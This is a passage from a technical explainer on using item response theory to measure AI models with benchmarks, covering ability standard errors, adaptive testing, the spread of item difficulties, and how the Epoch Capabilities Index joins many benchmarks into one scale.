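| Score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
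|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 0.14 |
| 75% | 3.1 points | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 0.24 |
| 98% | 1.0 point | 0.51 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 1.00 |

As a model's score approaches 100%, the error in the score shrinks but the error in the ability estimate grows, because the score curve is so flat there that a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. Getting a standard error of 0.14 in ability at a score of 98% would take about 2,550 such items.

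Without guessing, ability estimates are about as imprecise for AI models that solve almost none of the questions as for those that solve almost all of them. Guessing makes the estimates for the weakest models much less precise. If these were four-option questions and a model could solve 2% of them without guessing, the standard error of its ability estimate would be 2.1 instead of 0.51. An analyst therefore learns very little about frontier models from a benchmark when they can solve nearly all of it, and even less when it is multiple-choice and they can solve almost none of it without guessing.

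If a model scores exactly 0% or 100%, its ability estimate needs a prior or some other correction to stay finite. Li and colleagues use two such methods. During a test, they report the average of all plausible abilities, weighted by their probability. For their reference values, they use a likelihood estimate corrected for bias.

### Independence and the other assumptions

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the answers are independent given ability, a condition psychometricians call local independence. The condition fails when, among AI models of the same ability, success on one question makes success on another more likely, for example because both questions depend on the same passage. It does not fail merely because stronger models do better on both questions.

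When items are not independent, estimates look more precise than they are. If the 200 items above were really 40 sets of five near-copies, they would provide only as much information as 40 items, and the standard error at a 50% score would be 0.32 instead of 0.14. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found such dependence in widely used benchmarks by clustering prompts with similar content. Accounting for the clusters improved predictions on held-out data, which suggests that the dependence is more than a resemblance in wording.

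Analysts can check the independence assumption by subtracting the predicted chances from the actual answers and looking for pairs of questions whose differences correlate. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report this check for 2,815 medical examination questions, and no pair had a correlation beyond 0.20. However, the answers came from medical students, so the result doesn't show that the questions are independent for AI models.

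The formulas also assume that one ability is enough to describe each AI model, that the item curves have the stated shape, and that an item is equally hard for every AI model of a given ability. Few studies test whether their response model fits. Li and colleagues computed fit statistics for two earlier projects that had published none. One of them, TinyBenchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities per AI model from only 395 models, and its response model fitted poorly on all five benchmarks examined.

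### What is different about AI models as test takers

Examination boards calibrate items on thousands of people, but AI evaluators often have a hundred models or fewer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fitted the 2PL with 24 models, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) had 102. The uncertainty in an item's difficulty is at least 2/√N if the item has slope 1 and N models answered it. That is 0.41 for 24 models, 0.20 for 102 and 0.04 for 3,000. Simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* show the same square-root decline, so halving the error takes four times as many models. The uncertainty is larger for an item that few models solved, about 1.0 if only one of 24 did.

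Discrimination is even harder to estimate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 AI models on more than 5,000 safety questions. They warn that a 2PL fit without priors is usually unstable at that scale, so they added priors on the item properties and checked the results by fitting each half of the pool separately.

Many AI models are also closely related. The MMLU audit started with 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and these covered just 50 combinations of model family and size. Item difficulties estimated from two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.992, but both halves contain the same families, so the agreement doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new family.

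Li and colleagues ran a stricter test on the science benchmark ARC. They left out all 321 AI models in the Mixtral family, calibrated the items on the other 3,296 models, and then used a short test to estimate the abilities of the Mixtral models. The average error was 0.091, compared with 0.084 when they left out AI models at random.

Evidence is mixed on how similar related AI models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors across 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, but no clear difference between related and unrelated models. Neither result applies directly to item response theory, because a right-or-wrong table doesn't record which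 wrong answer a model gave, and an item that every model finds hard gets a high difficulty. The estimates are distorted when one family of models shares strengths and weaknesses that others lack, because the analysis then treats ten models from that family as ten independent sources of evidence.

Unlike a student, an AI model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against counting these repeated answers as separate test takers, because doing so makes the sample look bigger than it is. They can still help if the analyst averages each model's answers to an item into a success rate. In simulations with 100 items, *Item Response Scaling Laws* needed at least 64 test takers to recover Rasch difficulties accurately from right-or-wrong answers, but only two from success probabilities.

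The simulated probabilities had a random error of one percentage point, and reaching that precision on a 50–50 item takes 2,500 attempts. The simulation also assumed that the Rasch formula was exactly true. In that case, one AI model's known success rates would be enough to calculate every item's difficulty, using b = θ − ln(P/(1 − P)), once the zero point of the scale was chosen. Real AI models have individual strengths, and separating those strengths from item difficulty requires testing more models.

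New benchmarks often include items that no AI model solves, such as Arkoudas and Batzoglou's hardest proof tasks. A Rasch fit with priors treats these items like item 5 above and gives them all the same difficulty, whether they are slightly too hard for the best models or have a faulty answer key. The fitted scale can therefore show a cluster of items at the top that may not reflect their real difficulties.

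### Measuring ability with few items

Once an analyst has calibrated the items, a new AI model doesn't need to answer all of them. In computerised adaptive testing, the program starts from a guess at the model's ability, gives the model the item that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. It stops after a fixed number of items or once the standard error is small enough. Under the Rasch formula, the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

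Hofmann and colleagues built their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on this procedure. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, then tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training. They compared three methods to separate the effect of ability scoring from that of item selection. In the table below, rank distance is the gap between an AI model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same skill. Variation is how much the training curve fluctuates from one stage to the next, relative to its overall rise. Lower is better for both.

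| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Variation, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percent correct | 20.0 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, scoring by ability accounts for nearly all of the small improvement in ranking, and adaptive selection accounts for all of the reduction in wobble. A steadier curve makes jumps easier to identify because less of its movement is noise. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item MMLU test, compared with 0.75 in a random test of the same length. When Hofmann and colleagues used the standard error to decide when to stop testing, one AI model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

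Li and colleagues used the 3PL and a pool of more than 3,000 AI models. On HellaSwag, their adaptive tests used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. The resulting ability estimates differed from the full-set estimates by 0.157 on average, on a scale where AI models run from about −3 to 3. Estimates from 100 random items differed by 0.240. The adaptive tests' advantage mostly disappears when predicting percent correct. On HellaSwag, the adaptive test was off by 2.0 percentage points and the random one by 2.4. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the random items did slightly better.

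Zheng and colleagues avoided the shortage of AI models by using difficulties calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. They tested 38 AI models and stopped each test at a standard error of 0.3. The tests used about 37 questions each, or 1.3% of the full set of 2,815, and their results correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. Tests can't get much shorter at that precision. Without a prior, a test would need 45 items of slope 1, even if every item's difficulty perfectly matched the model's ability. Zheng and colleagues needed fewer because they started from a prior and chose items with steeper slopes.

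The savings look smaller in everyday use. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a deployed data-analysis agent with a benchmark of 519 questions. They calibrated on 287 earlier runs and predicted the full scores of 287 later ones. With 100 questions, Rasch-based adaptive testing was off by 2.92 percentage points, hardly better than random selection at 2.94, but adaptive testing based on a 2PL model with several abilities was off by only 1.97. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.37 for Rasch-based testing, 1.79 for random selection and 1.03 for the 2PL model. They still chose a fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because it was simpler to run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, with only about ten questions per test, adaptive selection cut the error by 18–34% compared with random selection on several safety benchmarks.

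Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that asking questions one after another takes longer, and that giving each AI model different questions makes results harder to compare and reproduce. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a new benchmark may have no calibrated items to choose from.

For tracking the frontier, the more serious problem is that calibration becomes outdated as new AI models are released. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in ability rose to 0.126, about 1.5 times the error with a random split and well above the error for an unfamiliar model family. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than the whole calibration pool soon reaches items that no model in the pool had solved, and the scale cannot distinguish between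 the difficulties of those items. They recommend refitting regularly with new models, which requires linking each new scale to the old one.

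## How are item difficulties spread in real AI benchmarks?

Item difficulties are public for at least 25 benchmarks. Sun and colleagues estimated and released them in October 2026. The 25 include three years of the AIME mathematics contest, three subjects from the exam MMLU-Pro and three sizes of one logic puzzle, so counting each of these families once gives 19. Evaluators usually publish only overall scores, so anyone who wants to estimate difficulties must first collect models' answers to individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive built to make this easier. It holds 10.7 million answers from 444 AI models to more than 160,000 items.

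### How tightly difficulties cluster

*Item Response Scaling Laws* reports very narrow spreads of difficulty for two language tests. The standard deviation was 0.19 for BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and 0.29 for HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 for the science test ARC-Challenge. The study used 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks with 37,682 questions. It fitted a version of the 2PL to the probability each checkpoint assigned to the correct option.

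The table shows how much ability an AI model must gain, given each of these spreads, for its score to rise from 10% to 90%. The calculations leave out guessing, assume a bell-shaped distribution of difficulties, and combine its spread with the item noise s. One column is for very steep item curves and the other is for Rasch curves.

| Benchmark | Spread of difficulty | Spread of discrimination | Climb if items are steep (s = 0.1) | Climb if items are Rasch (s = 1.7) |
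|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 4.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 4.6 |

BoolQ's score would rise 2.6 times as fast as ARC-Challenge's if the items were steep, but the three score curves would be almost the same with Rasch items.

In the study, BoolQ and HellaSwag have low, flat information curves, while ARC-Challenge has a clear peak. The low, flat curves suggest that the items in BoolQ and HellaSwag discriminate poorly between stronger and weaker models. The paper attributes the low information to the items being so alike, but similarity alone doesn't explain it, because items of equal difficulty that discriminated well would give a tall, narrow peak. The items in each benchmark therefore seem to be close in difficulty but weakly discriminating, so steady progress among small AI models shouldn't make scores on either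 benchmark jump.

The narrow spreads may also reflect the AI models tested more than the items. A small AI model that cannot do the task puts about 50% on each of BoolQ's two answers, which makes every question look equally hard. Guessing has the same effect at the hard end of any multiple-choice test. For example, if two four-option Rasch items have difficulties of 3 and 5, an AI model with ability 0 solves them 29% and 26% of the time, while one with ability 4 solves them 80% and 45% of the time. The two items would look nearly identical if only weak AI models were tested. Each benchmark also had its own fit, so 0.19 and 0.55 are not strictly in the same unit.

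Sun and colleagues used stronger AI models. For 21 of their 25 benchmarks, they tested 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times per item. For the other four, which test AI agents, they used public leaderboard results for 15 to 66 proprietary models. They fitted the Rasch formula to each benchmark separately, adding a guessing floor for multiple-choice items, and rescaled the difficulties from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest. Their "mismatch" is the average distance the items would have to move to be evenly spread. It would be about 0.25 if nearly all the items were at the middle of the range and about 0.5 if they were all at one end.

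Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a mismatch of 0.10 or more. An ordinary bell curve also has a sizeable mismatch, so these values alone don't show widespread clustering. The bell curve's mismatch grows with the number of items because larger samples reach further into the tails. The fourth column below therefore gives the value for a perfect bell curve with the same number of items as each benchmark.

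| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Bell curve of the same size | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.12 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.10 | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.11 | 0.066 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 675 | 0.064 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 30 | 0.079 | 0.07 | 0.158 |
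| SWE-bench-Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.08 | 0.149 |

By this standard, six benchmarks are clearly less even than a bell curve: the first three in the table, plus the coding set MBPP+, the instruction-following test IFEval and the medical test MedQA. The other 19 are close to a bell curve or more even. Some of the unevenness probably comes from the fitting. Items that all 12 AI models solve on every attempt get almost the same difficulty, so they pile up at the easy end, and unsolved items pile up at the hard end for the same reason. ScienceQA has the highest mismatch of the 25 benchmarks and the largest share of items that the AI models solved on nearly all or nearly none of their attempts.

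If AIME 2025's 30 item difficulties were scattered at random, the largest gap between neighboring difficulties would average about 0.14 of the range, so the actual gap of 0.158 is not unusual. For HumanEval's 164 items, the random average is about 0.035, and the actual largest gap is nearly five times that.

Sun and colleagues re-estimated the item difficulties with one AI model left out at a time, and the new estimates correlated at 0.99 with the originals on average. This shows that the order and relative spacing of the items are stable, but it doesn't confirm the size of the spread, because stretching all the difficulties by the same factor wouldn't change the correlation. Rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 also removes the unit, so the full range could represent two units of ability or ten. The mismatch can show that difficulties are bunched within a benchmark's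 range, but not how long AI models will take to pass through them.

### Are the hardest items hard enough?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 37 AI models on the exam's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers. They dropped the 85 questions that no model solved and fitted the 2PL to the other 428. The difficulties ranged from −2.06 to 5.67, with a median of 0.41. The median discrimination was 1.49.

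This is a wide range for an exam designed to be uniformly hard. Yet the test measures ability most precisely at moderate levels, and its precision drops sharply above θ = 0, where the strongest AI models are. Differences in discrimination help explain this. The typical computer science item has a difficulty of about 0.10 and a discrimination of 2.63, while the typical engineering item has a difficulty of 1.65 and a discrimination of only 0.77. The computer science item's peak information is therefore about 12 times as high. The score on the fitted items should rise fastest at moderate ability, then more slowly over a long tail of harder, less discriminating items. The fit can't be used to predict how the score would cover its last 17 percentage points, which belong to the 85 unsolved questions.

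Sharma and colleagues found that the median difficulty and the point of greatest precision changed with the fit's random starting values, though the order of the subjects was stable. Depending on those values, between 14% and 26% of items had discriminations above 5, which the researchers capped at 5. They also left guessing out of the model. The average accuracy was 17%, about what blind guessing would achieve on questions with six options. The actual questions had between 2 and 21 options. Leaving guessing out tends to make hard items look easier and less discriminating than they are.

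Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, avoided the problem of different units by fitting 11 benchmarks jointly, which placed all 41,871 items on one scale. They used right-or-wrong answers from 12 AI models, eight of them strong for their time and four deliberately weak. TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA-Diamond were the hardest benchmarks, while ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU were among the easiest. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, but the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Zhou and colleagues concluded that even the hardest questions were far below the level of the leading models.

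That conclusion is too strong, because Zhou and colleagues' response model gives each item a ceiling as well as a difficulty, a discrimination and a guessing floor. If strong AI models fail an item, the fit can lower its ceiling instead of raising its difficulty. Without a ceiling, an AI model with ability 3 would solve an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1 about 88% of the time. A ceiling of 40% would keep its success rate from exceeding 40%, yet the item's difficulty would still be 1. It is hard to tell from the data whether an item has a low ceiling or a high difficulty, since each item has four parameters and only 12 answers. When Zhou and colleagues refitted a random half of the items, the difficulties correlated at only 0.74 with those from the full fit.

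MMLU-Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder than MMLU, provides better evidence that difficult benchmarks become easy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 1,000 MMLU-Pro items using 72 AI models released after June 2024 and found that a substantial share of the items were very easy for those models. The paper measured difficulty as the proportion of credit those models earned, so its MMLU-Pro figures can't be compared with its MMLU figures, which came from 66 older models.

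### How many items have a clean transition?

Hu and colleagues' tests on line-ups of six AI models show how cleanly individual items go from unsolved to solved. They fitted each item with a success rate that never falls from the weakest model to the strongest, without assuming a logistic curve. The table gives the share of items they flagged because stronger models did worse than weaker ones, for a line-up of Qwen3 models (0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters) and for one that mixes developers.

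| Benchmark | Lowest and highest accuracy, Qwen3 | Items flagged, Qwen3 | Items flagged, mixed line-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 56%, 88% | 8% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 68%, 96% | 9% | 28% |
| PopQA | 13%, 28% | 20% | 27% |
| TriviaQA | 19%, 77% | 25% | 37% |
| MMLU | 41%, 85% | 32% | 31% |
| GPQA | 29%, 58% | 56% | 58% |

The study gives no single figure for the share of clean transitions, but its results set rough limits. If a clean transition means that an item's fitted success rate rises and the item has no flag, then in the Qwen3 line-up at most 44% of GPQA's items and at most 92% of MATH's qualify. For PopQA the share is between 18% and 38%, because 62% of its items have a flat fitted curve and some of those may also be flagged.

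An item's curve is often flat only because the item is too hard or too easy for the models tested. The best Qwen3 model answers 28% of PopQA's questions, so many of the flat items are probably too hard for all the models and could still have sharp transitions at higher ability. The weakest model solves 68% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so most of that benchmark's transitions probably lie at abilities below the weakest model's.

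Flags have several causes too. On GSM8K, 4% of items are flagged among Qwen2.5 models and 28% in the mixed line-up, which suggests that much of the disorder comes from differences between model families. Other flags result from mistakes in the benchmark. One GSM8K problem asks how many reports a man staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key has 360 because its author counted only to 11 a.m. The three largest Qwen3 models answered 1,800 all 20 times and scored zero, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the keyed answer 19 times.

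### Why difficulties bunch together

Some benchmark builders discard every question that current AI models can solve, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Suppose the submitted questions have bell-shaped difficulties, and a model solves every question below its ability level and none above it. Removing the easiest half then reduces the standard deviation to 60% of its original value, and removing the easiest 84% reduces it to 45%. If at least half are removed, the remaining questions are most densely packed just above the level of the models used for filtering, so the next generation would pass through the densest part first. Real filters are less precise, since a model can fail an easy question by chance. They also disproportionately keep questions with wrong answer keys, which good models tend to fail. The wide range that Sharma and colleagues found shows that filtering doesn't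 guarantee a tight cluster, at least when the questions come from many writers and subjects.

Taking all the questions from one kind of exam can have a similar effect, depending on the exam's purpose. A licensing exam has to separate candidates near a single pass mark, so its writers have a reason to include many items around that level, whereas an entrance exam has to rank applicants across a wide range. Two benchmarks that Sun and colleagues analysed fit this pattern. MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, has a mismatch of 0.157, compared with 0.13 for a bell curve of its size. Gaokao2023en, from China's university entrance exam, has 0.088, compared with 0.12. Two benchmarks are too few to establish the cause, and questions that are hard for people may not be hard for AI models.

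Writers with the same level of expertise may also produce questions of similar difficulty. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hardest items come from a small group of elite experts, and that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. If so, benchmark builders will stop at about the difficulty they can afford and include few harder items. Their evidence shows how much professionals on one hiring platform are paid, but it doesn't measure how difficult their questions are. The difficulties of GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level questions are also spread more evenly than a bell curve, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea.

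Near-duplicate questions also cause difficulties to cluster. Questions made from one template can share almost everything that determines their difficulty, so adding more of them makes the cluster larger without widening it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzed a deduction test from the bAbI benchmark, which asks questions such as which animal Emily the wolf fears. The items fell into three groups according to how AI models' results on them varied together, and the groups largely matched the answers. One group contained only items with the answer "sheep", and in another, 326 of the 329 items had the answer "wolf". Models' results vary together on the items in a group, but those items may not be equally difficult.

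Benchmark builders can counter clustering by writing items at several levels of difficulty, as METR did with tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Difficulty labels based on human judgement aren't enough to ensure an even spread. The MATH problems are labelled with five levels of difficulty, yet MATH-500 is one of the most uneven benchmarks that Sun and colleagues measured. ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles generated in a range of sizes, is much more even, with a mismatch of 0.080 and no gap larger than 0.027.

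Builders can also fill gaps in the difficulty range of an existing benchmark. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite items to aim at the middle of a gap, estimated each new item's difficulty from the answers of their original AI models, and repeated the process until an item came close enough to the target. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21–39%. They also removed items from crowded parts of the range. On Minerva-Math, this raised the correlation between its ranking of AI models and the ranking from seven other mathematics benchmarks from 0.60 to 0.79. Neither method can add items with reliable difficulty estimates above the level that the AI models used for calibration can handle, so adding harder items still requires stronger models.

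## How are many benchmarks joined into one capability scale?

Single benchmarks have short lives: by Epoch AI's estimate, they tend to saturate within one to three years. To follow progress for longer, Ho and colleagues joined many benchmarks into one scale, using overall scores because item-level answers are seldom public. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one large item, to which an AI model's "answer" is a score between 0 and 1:

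$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

C is the capability of AI model m, the same quantity as ability θ. D is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which an AI model should score 50% on it, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL formula with benchmarks in place of items. The fit estimates one number for each AI model and two for each benchmark. It does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

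### What a benchmark's slope measures

Ho and colleagues' reading of the slope as the spread of task difficulty is exact in one idealised case. Suppose every item has an exact threshold and the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, centred on D. Then the score is exactly σ(α(C − D)), and the standard deviation of the difficulties is

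$$\tau = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}\,\alpha} \approx \frac{1.81}{\alpha}$$

Doubling the slope halves the spread, so in this case a steep benchmark is simply one whose items cluster.

The slopes of real benchmarks differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical description of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. The values in the last row of the table come from the formula above.

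| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Spread of difficulty if items have exact thresholds | 23 points | 9 points |

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, frontier scores take two and a half years to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

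The two spreads in the last row are upper limits, since item noise also flattens a benchmark's curve. For some benchmarks, the slope can't describe item difficulties at all, because the scoring gives partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong. BALROG's score is average progress through a set of games, and the score on one creative-writing benchmark is an average mark against a rubric.

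### Comparing AI models that share no benchmark

The scale's main use is to compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose AI model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, AI model B only on a hard one, and a third AI model, the bridge, on both. The scores in this example are invented.

| AI model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 50% |
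| Bridge | 88% | 27% |

Let the easy benchmark have difficulty D = 0, and let both benchmarks have slope α = 1. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the score. On the easy benchmark, A scored 73% and the bridge scored 88%, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. The bridge scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3, which is 2 units above A's. If these values are right, B would score 95% on the easy benchmark and A would score 12% on the hard one, which can be tested.

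The answer depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.5, the bridge's score of 27% would place it 2 units below that benchmark instead of 1. The hard benchmark and B would then both be at 4, and B would be 3 units ahead of A. One bridge is not enough to determine the slope because, with the easy benchmark fixed, there are four scores and five unknowns (three abilities, plus the hard benchmark's difficulty and slope). A second bridge adds two scores and only one unknown. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, a score of 50% on the hard one would indicate a slope of 1, and a score of 38% would indicate 0.5.

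Real bridges are often weaker than these. In an early table of ECI data from Epoch AI, only five models had scores on both GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME contest).

| AI model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 115.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 122.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 122.2 |
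| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 125.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 126.1 |

All five AI models score near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of the other, where scores are a poor measure of ability. Both versions of GPT-4 did clearly better than Llama 3.1-8B on the arithmetic but worse on the contest problems. Rounding alone can have a large effect on scores this low. A reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) differ by 1.1 between those two values, compared with 0.04 for a whole point of rounding around 50%. None of the AI models in the table had scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so those two can be compared only through a chain of other benchmarks. The full index has dozens of benchmarks and many more paths between them, so it does not depend on these five AI models alone.

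### The data, the fit and the checks

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They also left out about 100 scores from before 2023, because so few models from those years had been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and collected the other scores from leaderboards, papers and developers' reports.

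Ho and colleagues fit the model by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. They add regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that works much like a prior. The computation takes a few seconds.

Like the 2PL, the formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit is therefore the gain in capability that raises an AI model's score on WinoGrande from 50% to 73%. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, is at 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changes the estimates very little.

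That leaves 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. Ten-fold cross-validation is a more useful check, in which the analyst hides a tenth of the scores, predicts them from the rest, and repeats this for each tenth. The logistic curve explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Predictions are better for benchmarks with more scores. The share of variation explained averages 71% on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

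The effect of a 10-point score error on the ability scale depends on the benchmark's slope. At the midpoint of a benchmark with slope 1, the error corresponds to 0.4 units, or about nine months of frontier progress at the paper's estimate of 0.55 units a year. At slope 5, it corresponds to less than two months. For an AI model with seven scores, roughly the average in these data, such errors partly cancel out unless they are all in the same direction.

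Benchmark scores might overstate capability if developers tune their models for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results leading laboratories had publicly reported with benchmarks whose results none of them had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that the two groups were about equally hard. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37). However, with only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

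### How the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method

The ECI began in 2025 as a public, regularly updated version of this scale. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper, and some of its staff co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch.

To get numbers in a convenient range, Epoch stretches and shifts the raw capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150:

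$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI explains that a value such as 140 is meaningful only in comparison with other AI models' values. The scale has no maximum. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. At the slopes given above, an AI model at 174 should score 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can now hardly separate the leading AI models.

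Epoch keeps old, saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K and HellaSwag in the index because the scale would lose its links to earlier AI models without them, as its staff explained in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. New results can change old values because Epoch refits all the values together each time. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the early table and 147 in a later one, although the two anchors had not changed.

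Epoch originally required an AI model to have scores on at least four benchmarks to enter the index. It now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization (rescaling to a common range). If a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all its scores, including those outside this range.

*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy calculation to show how much precision is lost near the top of a benchmark. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts an AI model at an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows about fivefold because the calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, and the curve of score against ECI is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%. If noise shrinks towards the extremes, as Epoch now assumes, the same formula gives an uncertainty of about 1.7 instead of 4. The width of an error bar at the frontier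 therefore depends heavily on an assumption about noise that is hard to check with few scores.

Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each AI model. In one of its tables Epoch AI gives these values:

| AI model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The intervals are three to five points wide, comparable to the gaps between successive AI models, so this table alone is not enough to be confident that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of o1.

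### The Bayesian revision

Ho and colleagues drew each error bar in the 2025 paper by moving an estimate away from its best value until the fit became 5% worse. The bars had no firm statistical meaning, because the 5% figure isn't tied to a stated confidence level. In autumn 2026 Epoch replaced least squares with a Bayesian response model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

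The logistic formula is unchanged. What is new is an explicit account of how actual scores scatter around the expected one, written μ. Epoch AI assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that lives entirely between 0 and 1, with mean μ and

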